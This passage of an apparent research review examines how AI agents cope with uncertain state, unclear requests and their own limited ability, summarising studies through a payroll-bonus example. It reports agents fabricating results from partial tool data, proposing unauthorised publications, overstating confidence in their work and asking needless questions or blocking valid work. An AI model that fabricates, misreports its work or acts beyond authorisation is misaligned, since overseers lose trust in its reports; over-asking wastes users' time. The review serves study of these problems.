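The agent can safely repeat a lookup, because reading changes nothing, but each failure makes a long outage more likely. Suppose that after the first timeout, a brief fault and an outage lasting past the payroll deadline are equally likely, and that each retry works half the time if the fault is brief. The first retry then has a 25% chance of working. If retries keep failing, the chance falls to 17%, 10%, 5.6% and then 2.9%. A retry costs $1 and, if it works, saves the $20 cost of asking the officer, so it is worthwhile only while its chance of working is above 5%. The agent should therefore retry up to four times, then ask the officer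 and explain that the ledger is unavailable. If waiting for the officer would delay Sarah's pay, the calculation should include the cost of that delay.

### Supplying and withholding the deciding record

*From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do with and without the record that settles a question about state. The models had to work out which version of a file counted as the published one. In one pair of cases, the older version of a logging policy removed login details from a system's logs, and the newer version also removed cookies. Git listed the older version, but a later run had produced the newer one. The model should have adopted the newer version in the case where an outside publishing service had accepted it, and left the file alone in the case where the service had rejected it. Only the service's receipts distinguished the two cases.

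Testing two models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini) on several variations of four such scenarios produced 32 cases. The models resolved none of them when they saw both versions but no receipts, and all 32 when they also had the receipts.

The score of zero understates how well the models did. Without receipts, they never adopted a version they should not have. In the logging pair, both models blocked, which the scoring counted as unresolved even when the right file was already in place. Blocking would have been a good first step for an agent that could ask someone for the receipt. However, the prompt included the policy on which publishing channel counted, which made it easier to notice what was missing.

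The paired design also explains why memorised knowledge cannot settle this kind of uncertainty. Suppose a model should publish in one case and hold in the other, but everything it can see is the same in both. It must then publish with the same probability p in each case, so it is right with probability p in the first and 1 − p in the second, which averages 1/2 whatever p is. More training does not change this. Similarly, the request to give Sarah her bonus is worded identically in a month when she is owed it and in a month when a colleague has already paid it, so no answer learned in training can be right in both.

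Training can still teach a model how common each case is. If 10% of such requests are duplicates, a model that always pays will be right 90% of the time but will pay twice in the other 10%. Learning to check the ledger would be more useful.

### Checking whether an action worked

A timeout on a payment is more dangerous than a timeout on a lookup. If half of the payments that time out have gone through, resending one has an expected cost of $1,000, using the figures above.

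Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues simulated this problem with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, and two office tasks. One task was to open a customer account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed updates, partial successes and conflicts at three frequencies. One version of the agent retried after an error without checking anything. The other acted through a program that checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying. The program also labelled each attempt with an idempotency key, which lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it.

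At the highest fault level, with 25 runs per condition, the unchecked agent repeated an action in 72% of customer runs and 76% of invoice runs. The program cut both figures to 20% and raised completion of the customer task from 64% to 100%. Some completed runs must have included a repeated action, so the completion rate alone would have hidden the duplicates. The experimenters had told the unchecked agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. Their comparison therefore shows how much the two safeguards together can reduce repeated actions and improve completion, but not how often an agent would check without being told to.

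In a smaller comparison at the medium fault level, an agent that checked and never retried completed about 80% of customer tasks, with duplicates in 20%, while one that checked and then retried if necessary completed about 72%, with duplicates in 28%. The difference may be noise, but the result gives no reason to prefer retrying over stopping and reporting the problem.

The checking program can find that the action worked, that it failed, or that the outcome is unknown. If the outcome stays unknown, however, the program reports to the model that the action failed. This leaves out information that is important for deciding whether to escalate. A payroll officer who is told that a payment failed may send it again, when knowing that the outcome was unknown would have given them a reason to check the bank first.

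The system that Li, Xu and colleagues designed distinguishes unknown outcomes from confirmed failures. If a lookup cannot establish whether a publication went through, the system holds the attempt as pending and does not retry. If the lookup confirms that nothing went through, the system can retry after checking that the permissions still hold. In a test on 120 scripted cases, a version without this recovery step published nothing unsafe but left some legitimate publications unresolved. It correctly completed 54 of the 60 legitimate publications, while the full system completed all 60.

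### Early errors that spread

An agent's mistake at one step can affect later steps. If the agent misreads the ledger and writes "bonus not yet paid" in its log, it may later treat that sentence as fact. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues call this a "spiral of hallucination". In their method, the agent states its confidence and its reasons for doubt at every step, and both stay in the history it reads at later steps. If its confidence falls below a threshold, the agent reconsiders the step. It generates three alternatives and favours an action that has high confidence and is consistent across them.

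A standard agent that alternates reasoning and actions succeeded on 63.6% of tasks in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 29.3% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Having the agent record its doubts and reconsider in response raised success to 74.3% and 42.9%. Recording the doubts alone gave only 65.7% and 31.4%, so most of the gain came from acting on them.

Reconsidering can also make matters worse. Confidence often rose more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, because the agent had convinced itself that a bad plan was sound. The method turned 14.3% of tasks from failure to success and 3.6% from success to failure. The paper describes these as shares of the standard agent's failures and successes, but the difference between them matches the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld only if both are shares of all tasks. When the state is uncertain, the agent can't tell from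 rereading the log whether the bonus went out, so reconsidering helps only if it leads the agent to check the ledger again.

### Whether agents check, and whether they act on what they find

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, reports that most approaches for agents decide whether to call a tool and do not address errors in what the tool returns. Such errors could mislead even a capable agent that checks the state of its environment, so the ability to check may not remove the need to give state uncertainty special treatment.

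Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford's *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents with deliberately broken tools on 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and compared each agent's final answer with the correct one. Of 2,100 runs, 17.3% ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The type of fault mattered more than the model. When the operating system denied access to a file, the agent failed openly in 78.1% of runs and fabricated an answer in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error message, the agent fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Similarly, a payroll agent that received half the ledger could wrongly conclude that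 nobody had paid Sarah.

In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Repeat calls are an imperfect measure of checking, because the faults persisted when the call was repeated and the agent could have checked with another tool. But 27.8% of the 554 runs ended in fabrication, so in those runs the agent either did not check or checked without success. Instructing the agent to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. The instruction did not help with partial data (38% before and 40% after), presumably because an agent cannot report missing rows it has not noticed.

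In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice faulty tool results, using 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an error message, and in 58.8% where it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly. Detection did not improve when two of the models were asked to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected.

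If 5% of tool results were silently wrong in this way, only about one in ten of the problems the agents reported would be real (0.05 × 0.588 true alarms against 0.95 × 0.268 false ones). An agent that escalated every one would mostly interrupt people over false alarms.

The evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But in Kraishan's trials, models built for extended reasoning detected problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, though the reasoning models changed their next action more often and recovered from faults at about the same rate. None of these studies tested the strongest current models, which may check more reliably.

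Noticing a problem is also only weakly linked to solving it. For a given type of fault, trials in which agents noticed something were somewhat more likely to end well, but the link was no longer statistically clear once Kraishan also accounted for the model used. Agents may also need to know what to do next. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, used a program to check each tool result against simple rules, such as that a price must be positive. When a result broke a rule, the program added a warning and a list of tools the agent could use to recover. On 80 tasks with hidden faults, average completion across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, the same warning without the list of tools produced no gain.

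Their program caught 79.6% of hidden faults and raised false alarms on 1.39% of good results, so if 5% of results were wrong, about three in four of its warnings would be correct. Detection fell to 46% for faults outside the types of rule the program had learned. The comparison with Kraishan's agents is rough because the tasks and faults differ. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that none of the six common programs it surveyed for running models or routing requests to them adds notes to failed tool results, so developers who want such warnings have to add them themselves.

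An agent that has the right evidence may still not act on it. In a second test, Li, Xu and colleagues gave two models the relevant records in situations where publishing would have been unauthorised. With the raw records, DeepSeek V4 Flash proposed publishing in all eight of its situations and GPT-5.4 Nano in one of eight. With the same facts in a structured format, DeepSeek never proposed publishing, but it gave no usable decision in seven of the eight situations. GPT-5.4 Nano proposed publishing in six.

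The experimenters then passed the proposals from the structured format through a program that checked the records itself at the moment of publication. It blocked all six unsafe proposals and carried out all 12 valid ones. In 24 live runs, they also changed permissions during the work, and the checks stopped all 12 publications affected by the change and allowed the other 12. Such a program removes the need to trust the agent's reading of the evidence, but it requires a record that everyone accepts as correct. If the ledger and the bank disagree about Sarah's bonus and no rule determines which one counts, a person has to decide.

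## Unclear user intent

An agent can have accurate records and still not know what the user wants. The request "Give Sarah the retention bonus before payroll closes" can be unclear in three ways. It may lack a parameter the tool needs, such as the bonus amount. It may have several readings, as when two employees called Sarah both have retention agreements. Or it may contradict another instruction, as when the user has also said that nobody gets a bonus before their annual review, and Sarah's review falls after payroll closes.

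A payment tool will usually reject a call with no amount, but it will accept either Sarah and has no field for the review, so the agent has to notice those two problems itself. Each of the three problems needs its own question. The agent can ask for the amount, offer a choice between the two Sarahs, or ask which instruction takes priority. If the conflicting instructions came from different people, it also has to find out whose instruction counts, which is a matter of permission.

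Default values can hide even a missing parameter. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to text Maya about party supplies. The agent uses the default number, which is Maya's work phone. The message goes through, so the agent gets no warning that it guessed.

### Why a lookup cannot settle an unstated preference

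An agent can make a question unnecessary by checking the records first. Suri and colleagues imagine a user asking a phone assistant to call "Alex from work". The contact list has two people called Alex, but only one has a work number.

When the records fit both readings, as with the two Sarahs, the agent can't look up the answer because the user hasn't written down which one they meant. Past behaviour is only weak evidence, since a user who requested bonuses for Sarah in sales two years running may mean Sarah in legal this time. Some users have not yet decided, and the agent's question prompts them to.

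This also makes training difficult. As with unknown state, the same words can call for different actions, so a request may have no single correct answer. If developers mark the more common preference as correct, the model learns to apply it to everyone. CondAmbigQA, a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous questions, avoids this by pairing each question with several possible intentions, each with its own correct answer.

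Developers can instead train the decision to ask. They usually take a complete request, delete a detail, and give the original to a simulated user (a second language model that answers the agent's questions). Most of the experiments below use a version of this method. It clearly labels when the agent should have asked, but the label depends on what the experimenters deleted. A request they count as complete may still leave out something a real user would care about.

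### What a question is worth

Like the value of a lookup, the value of a question is the expected gain in outcome from having the answer, minus the cost of getting it:

value = E_r[ max_a E(U(a) | r) ] − max_a E(U(a)) − C

U(a) is how good the result of action a is for the user, r is the user's reply, and C is the penalty for asking. The first term is the expected U of the best action after each possible reply, averaged over the replies. The second is the expected U of the best action the agent could take now.

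Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the user means Sarah in sales and a 40% chance that they mean Sarah in legal. Asking would take $5 worth of the user's time. In the first case, both Sarahs have approved bonuses in the same batch, and the payroll system can release only whole batches. The agent will release the batch whichever Sarah the user means, so the answer is worth nothing, the question has a value of −$5, and the agent should not ask it.

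In the second case, the agent has to pay one Sarah individually, and paying the wrong one costs $1,500 in unrecovered money and corrections. Its best guess is Sarah in sales, which has a 40% chance of being wrong and so an expected cost of 0.40 × $1,500 = $600. A reliable answer removes that cost, so asking, which costs $5, saves an expected $595. The agent should ask whenever the chance of paying the wrong Sarah is above about 0.33% ($5/$1,500).

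Whether an action can be undone affects whether the agent should ask. In a third case, the agent is only preparing a draft that the user will read anyway, and correcting the name takes $8 of the user's time. Guessing then has an expected cost of $3.20, which is less than the $5 cost of asking.

| Situation | Expected cost of acting on the best guess | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
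| Both bonuses are in one batch | $0 | $5 | Act |
| The agent pays one Sarah directly | $600 | $5 | Ask |
| The user will review a draft | $3.20 | $5 | Act |

The answer would remove about 0.97 bits of uncertainty in all three cases, so the amount of uncertainty cannot determine whether to ask. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking when the user has to arrive could settle the choice, while asking which airline they prefer would reveal something about them without helping the agent choose a flight.

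The formula assumes that the agent makes good use of the reply. Leaving aside the burden of asking, an agent that always picks the best action cannot expect to do worse by hearing an answer, because it can ignore the answer. Huang and colleagues point out that a real agent may misuse an answer and do worse. The same question can therefore be worth more to one agent than to another, and its value can change as an agent is trained.

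### KnowNo and calibrated sets of actions

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, an influential early method for robots that follow spoken-style instructions, which does not calculate the value of a question. A user might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. A language model proposes four possible actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability.

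Those probabilities may be wrong, so KnowNo uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide which options to keep. The developers collect example situations for which they know the correct action. To aim for 85% success, they set the cutoff so that the correct action's probability met it in at least about 85% of the examples. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option at or above the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.20 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30. The robot keeps both, so it asks, whereas it would have acted if only one option had remained.

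A robot arm sorting toy food according to a simulated person's preferences succeeded in 38% of trials without help. With KnowNo, it succeeded in 74%, close to the target of 75%, and asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler method added options until their total probability, as estimated by the model, reached a target. It needed help at 72% of steps to perform about as well, and at 87% when the experimenters set its target to 75%. Ren and colleagues report that, across their experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

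With a worse model, KnowNo keeps its success rate by asking for help more often. In a kitchen task, replacing PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5 raised the rate of help requests from 67% to 86%. The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the calibration examples, the robot's description of its surroundings is accurate, and the person answers correctly. It is also an average over situations and gives no extra weight to disastrous mistakes. KnowNo asks whenever more than one option remains, regardless of how much harm a wrong choice would do.

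Some later methods look for the specific detail missing from a request, and others estimate whether knowing that detail would improve the result.

### Uncertainty over tool parameters

Suri and colleagues' SAGE-Agent does the first of these and part of the second. A language model lists possible tool calls and marks any unknown parameter values. The system then scores each call by multiplying together one number per parameter: 1 for a value the model has filled in, 1/n for a blank with n possible values, and a very small number for an open-ended blank. It normalises the scores and treats each one as the probability that the user wants that call.

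SAGE-Agent scores a question by how much the answer is expected to raise the probability of the most likely call. Suppose a user asks to pay Sarah, but there are two employees named Sarah and three possible pay dates. Each of the six possible calls has a probability of 1/6. Learning which Sarah the user means would raise the highest probability to 1/3, and learning the date would raise it to 1/2. SAGE-Agent would therefore rank the question about the date higher.

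The system subtracts a penalty each time it asks about the same parameter again. It stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a set fraction of the probability of the best tool call. Each reply narrows the possible values, which may also make further questions unnecessary.

Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench, a set of simulated tasks involving documents, vehicle controls, share trading, travel and files. They made many of the ambiguous requests by hiding up to three values from a successful tool call. They report that SAGE-Agent had 7–39% higher coverage on ambiguous tasks than strong methods based on prompting or uncertainty scores, while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. They also used SAGE-Agent's uncertainty scores to weight rewards in training, which raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% on When2Call, a test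 of whether a model uses tools when it should.

The approach has two weaknesses for an agent that handles payments. It treats all wrong calls as equally bad, so it would ask about the date before asking about Sarah, even if a late payment cost $10 and a payment to the wrong person cost $1,500. It also relies on the language model to mark unknown parameters. If the model invents an amount, the system treats the amount as certain and has no reason to ask about it.

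### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

A single low confidence score could mean that the task is hard or that the request is vague, and only a vague request calls for a question to the user. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore has the model report two numbers at every step. Before choosing an action, the model rates its uncertainty about the request as 0 if the goal is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference that the request leaves out, and 1 if critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification. After choosing an action, it rates its confidence that the action will help. The method needs only a prompt, so developers can use it with models whose internal workings they cannot see.

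Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld, the simulated shop and household. A shopping request might no longer specify a colour, and a household task might become "put a mug somewhere". Five models, including GPT-5.1, each attempted 100 tasks in each environment. The score was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests it caught. In the household tasks, the two-number method averaged 0.68, which was 73% higher than a method that reported a single confidence score and 36% higher than a version in which the agent could read its earlier scores. In the shopping tasks, it had the highest F1 of the three methods with every model.

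These comparisons are good evidence that asking a separate question about the request reveals doubts that a single score misses. The absolute results are much weaker. Because half the tasks were incomplete, an agent that asked every time would get an F1 of 0.67. The two-number method barely beat that in the household tasks and averaged only 0.46 in the shopping tasks. In the shopping tasks, it decided correctly whether to ask 49% of the time on average, about the same as chance. GPT-5.1 caught only about 10% of the incomplete shopping requests.

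Some of these errors may come from the labels, since a shopping request that mentions a colour can still leave out the size. The model may also wrongly attribute a failure to the request when it has another cause. The extra reporting may also slightly reduce task success. Across all five test environments, average success was 28.6% with a single score and 27.0% with the two-number method, although a difference that small could be noise.

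### Rewarding questions by what they reveal

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model, the clarifier, to work alongside an agent. After each tool call, the clarifier looks at the result and either asks the user a question or stays silent. Its reward for a question is

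R = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

G is the user's true goal, written as L tokens (words or parts of words), x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and answer. The reward is zero if the model asks nothing, and log 2, or about 0.69, if the exchange doubles the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the goal's tokens.

During training, Deng and colleagues had the simulated user give out details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If it revealed the whole goal whenever the clarifier asked "Can you tell me more?", the clarifier would get as much reward for vague questions as for precise ones.

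Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier on retail tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the τ²-bench customer-service tasks, and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one comparison, an agent without a clarifier averaged 15.4% success across the two areas. With an untrained clarifier, which asked 4.2 times per task, the agent averaged 14.9%. With the trained clarifier, which asked 1.3 times per task, it averaged 17.8%. Success fell to 13.2% when the training reward came from another language model's judgment of the questions' quality. Across five different agents, Deng and colleagues report an average gain of 3.7% over no clarification, with only 0.3 extra steps per task.

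The reduction in pointless questions is clearer than the gain in success. In the comparison above, the trained clarifier added about two successes in the 115 retail tasks and one or two in the 50 airline tasks. The clarifier also steps in after a tool call, which works well if a search has failed for lack of information but is a problem for irreversible actions. A payment to the wrong Sarah would go through before the clarifier could ask which one the user meant.

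Rewarding questions for the information they gain can also favour questions that do not help. Huang and colleagues' CLEAT instead trains on the value of each question. The agent completes the task several times with the question and several times without it, starting from the same point in the conversation and with the same hidden goal. The difference in average score is the training label. Using a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings they tested. It scored 63.7% on a travel-planning task, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative, but led by less than one point on τ²-bench's telecom tasks.

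Huang and colleagues then used information gain instead of estimated value to choose which questions the agent tried during training. Compared with no guidance, this improved results in four of six settings but lowered them by 3.3 points in the airline tasks and 2.0 points in the telecom tasks. Guidance by estimated value did better than guidance by information gain in all six settings. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task. Their method has to replay the same conversation many times, which real users would not tolerate.

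### Which details matter, and which the user can supply

Software engineering is useful for studying missing details because automated tests show whether the finished code works. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite 500 reports of real software problems, leaving out certain kinds of information. A coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% on a sample of 700 rewritten ones.

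Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated how strongly each kind of information was linked to success, using a method that divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs. Error details, such as the message the program displayed, had the strongest link, with a score of 0.183. Guidance on how to fix the problem scored 0.098, and a description of the expected behaviour scored 0.057. The order may reflect the fact that an error message can point the agent to the faulty code, but the margins of error overlap, so the ranking is tentative. They also argue that the details people leave out most often are not the most useful ones. Their figures conflict on this point, since their table lists error details as missing from 65% of reports and expected behaviour from 33%, while their text reverses the two.

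A question about an important detail is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could observe, such as the web address in an error message, while unanswerable ones tended to be about the program's internal state. In the payroll example, a department head can say which Sarah they meant but probably not which accounting code the payment needs, so the agent should ask the payroll officer for the code.

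They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI to ask relevant and answerable questions. The coding agent solved 36.8% of the incomplete reports with CLARITI's questions, matching its success with questions from GPT-5. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. However, GPT-5 also wrote the incomplete reports, simulated the user and judged which questions were answerable, so the results may partly reflect its tendencies.

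### Asking too much

Unnecessary questions take time and can also lower the quality of the result. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested this on questions about financial tables, about 16% of them ambiguous. On a measure of overlap with the correct answer, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.312 when it answered directly and 0.177 when a prompt made it ask for clarification every time. On another dataset, where 79% of the questions were ambiguous, always asking raised the share of exactly correct answers from 5.8% to 7.6%.

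When the model could choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the ambiguous ones. Li, Wu and Meng then trained it with a reward for asking about ambiguous questions and a penalty for asking about clear ones. The trained model asked about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its score rose to 0.795. But because clear questions were much more common, about 60% of its requests for clarification would still have been unnecessary. These tests did not involve tools, so they do not show how often an agent would interrupt someone during a longer task.

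One view is that an agent should ask the user a question only when the answer could change what it does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system built on this principle. REVOIR keeps a short list of things the user might want, predicts how the user would answer a question in each case, and estimates how good its next action would be after each answer. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

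In simulated cooking tasks where the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of the preferences without examples of other users' preferences. This was roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but REVOIR asked 11 times fewer questions. With examples, it satisfied 56–59%, about 6 points more than the agent that always asked. The experimenters set only a tiny penalty for each question, so REVOIR must have skipped most questions because it estimated that they would bring no benefit. This is good evidence that an agent can ask much less without doing worse.

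Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a version of CondAmbigQA in which the user could correct a wrong answer. In their comparison, only REVOIR relied on those corrections and reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Giving ordinary models more time to reason did not have the same effect. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, apparently because it spent the extra effort composing an answer.

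Limiting questions this way only works if the agent can estimate their value. An agent that hasn't identified the second Sarah won't ask which one the user means. The experiments also used simulated users, who always reply, while a real user may ignore a question or misunderstand it. If nobody answers before payroll closes, the right recipient is still unclear. The agent should hold the payment and send both names and the deadline to someone who can reach the user or decide on their behalf.

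## Doubt about the agent's own ability

Once the user has said which Sarah they mean, the payroll agent still has to calculate the bonus and pay it. It may lack a tool it needs, or it may have the right tools and use them badly.

### Missing tools and unreliable skill

An agent can usually spot a missing tool by comparing the steps of the task with its tool list. Suppose paying Sarah also means amending a tax return the company has already filed, but the agent's tools can only submit new returns. More skill would not help, so the agent can escalate before it starts. The agent can still miss a gap if it doesn't foresee a step, or if a tool can't do everything in its description. It may also settle for a substitute, such as submitting a second new return instead of an amendment. AgentAbstain, a benchmark covered in a later section, includes tasks with insufficient tools.

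An agent can't judge from its tool list how well it will do a task. In the earlier example, Sarah had changed her hours twice and taken unpaid leave, and the agent had recomputed 47 of 50 past bonuses correctly. That is 94%, but with only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 84% to 98%. The past cases also have to resemble Sarah's for the rate to apply to her. If only four of the 50 employees had taken unpaid leave, and the agent got two of those four wrong, 94% is far too high an estimate for her case.

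### Whether models recognise that ability is the problem

*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell why they are unsure. Its benchmark, ConfuseBench, covers uncertainty from missing documents, ambiguous questions and the model's own limited ability. The benchmark draws on five existing datasets: two of general questions, two of questions for an expert or technical assistant, and one of tool-use tasks in which the correct answer is a sequence of tool calls.

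Liu, Peng and colleagues looked for cases of limited ability by giving a model a question along with documents that contained the answer. If the model still got it wrong, they attributed the failure to limited ability. If it got the answer right, they removed some of the documents at random, added others from a search, and attributed any failure that followed to missing documents. One dataset already had suitable ambiguous questions. In the other four, they used GPT-4o to make clear questions vague by removing or altering details, and counted a question as ambiguous if the model failed on it but succeeded after a clarification. From each of the five datasets, they selected 50 cases of missing documents, 50 of ambiguity and 30 of limited ability, for a total of 650.

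Each model then had to choose between searching for documents, asking a simulated user and reasoning step by step. Reasoning was the right choice when the problem was the model's own ability. The six models chose correctly in 41% to 55% of cases, while always asking the user would have been correct in about 38%. The results also include how often four of the models recognised each cause.

| Model | Missing documents | Ambiguous question | Limited ability |
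|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 76% | 20% |
| Llama-3-70B | 12% | 97% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 94% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 85% | 14% |

The models far too often attributed their uncertainty to ambiguity in the question. In one example, the user wants the best yoga class in New York, but the only document available is about classes in London. Instead of searching again, the model may ask whether the user meant London. A payroll agent with the same tendency would respond to a hard calculation by asking the department head to clarify an already clear request.

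When a model did identify its own ability as the problem, it was right only 22% to 33% of the time. Ability was the actual problem in 23% of the benchmark's cases, so these diagnoses were little better than picking cases at random. The labels may be part of the reason. Like the labels used in abstention training, they come from a model's errors, and a question that is too hard for one model may be easy for another. Liu, Peng and colleagues excluded questions that the model under test could already answer, which removes some of these mismatches.

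Accuracy improved when the model wrote a follow-up question before deciding what was wrong. If the follow-up only rephrases the original question, the model probably has an ability problem. Otherwise, the model is given a made-up answer to the follow-up and asked for a different one. If it can easily give one, such as replacing "New York" with "London" when the follow-up is "Which city?", that suggests only the user can settle the question. If it just repeats the made-up answer, the follow-up probably concerns a fact the model should look up. This method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49% to 61% and Llama-3-70B's from 41% to 55%.

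All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may diagnose themselves better. Studies have looked at whether newer models can predict their own success, a related skill.

### Predictions before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. One copy of each model wrote the code, and another copy estimated the chance that it would work. The second copy could read files but not run code. The table compares the average estimates with the share of tasks that succeeded.

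| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reviewing the finished code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs in it | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Nearly all the estimates are much too high, so the models are poorly calibrated. In a calibrated model, tasks with a 70% estimate succeed 70% of the time. To be useful for deciding which tasks to escalate, the estimates also need to discriminate, which means that successes should get higher estimates than failures. An agent that succeeds on 35% of tasks and gives every task a 35% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for this decision.

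The models were also poor at telling successes from failures. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the estimate made after an ordinary review was higher for the success 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, although the model had less information then. With only 100 tasks, that difference could be noise, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code may raise the reviewer's confidence. In one task, the model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on a detail it could not look up. After seeing a neat solution, it gave 82%, but the solution failed.

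Suppose a company had sent work to a human reviewer only when the model estimated the chance of success at below 70%. After an ordinary review by the model, 72% of the failed attempts would not have reached the reviewer. Telling the model to look for bugs reduced this to 45%, but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

Looking for bugs did not always help models tell good code from bad. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about as much for successes (11 points) as for failures (12 points), and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave much better calibration. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for failures and 8 for successes, which suggests that it found real faults, although a gap of that size could also be due to chance.

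A fall in confidence during a task would have been a poor trigger for escalation in the Claude runs. Confidence fell in 97% of them, by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed, so escalating after a large drop would have interrupted successful runs slightly more often than failed ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), agents working on 499 software tasks estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues saw in Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models, tasks and set-ups, so it is hard to say why. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than after their first tool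 call, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

Lin and colleagues show how an average can hide this kind of drift. They had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answer 300 questions by searching for information in up to six steps. At the first step, the model's average estimate of its chance of success was 49%, and 66% of runs succeeded. At the sixth, the estimate was still 45%, but only 2 of the 15 runs that got that far succeeded. A single correction fitted to all the steps made calibration look almost perfect overall but left the late overconfidence nearly unchanged. Fifteen runs is a small sample, but a company that tunes an escalation threshold on short tasks should not expect it to work on long ones.

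### When failure costs the agent something

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding jobs in a row. A model earned $1 for each accepted job it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. The experimenters chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the jobs it could do would earn about 50 cents per offer.

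The models that Barkan and colleagues tested made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted jobs they should have declined. Better estimates should therefore improve their decisions about which jobs to decline. By contrast, the small open models that Moon tested barely responded to a stated threshold, even when they had accurate estimates of their chance of being right.

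Experience helped some models. After seeing the results of earlier jobs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 was shown similar failures but kept accepting nearly as many jobs as before, and roughly broke even. Sonnet had become more cautious, but no better at telling which jobs it could do. Showing an agent its record may therefore make it escalate more often without making it better at choosing which cases to escalate.

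### Why confidence in each step is not confidence in the task

The earlier figure of 67% came from multiplying a 98% chance of success across twenty steps. It assumes that the 98% is accurate, that the steps fail independently, and that the agent cannot repair a failure. The result changes a great deal if any of these assumptions is wrong.

| Twenty steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
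| 98% each, independent, no repairs | 67% |
| The same, but the true rate is 95% | 36% |
| 98% each, independent, and the agent repairs half of its failures | 82% |
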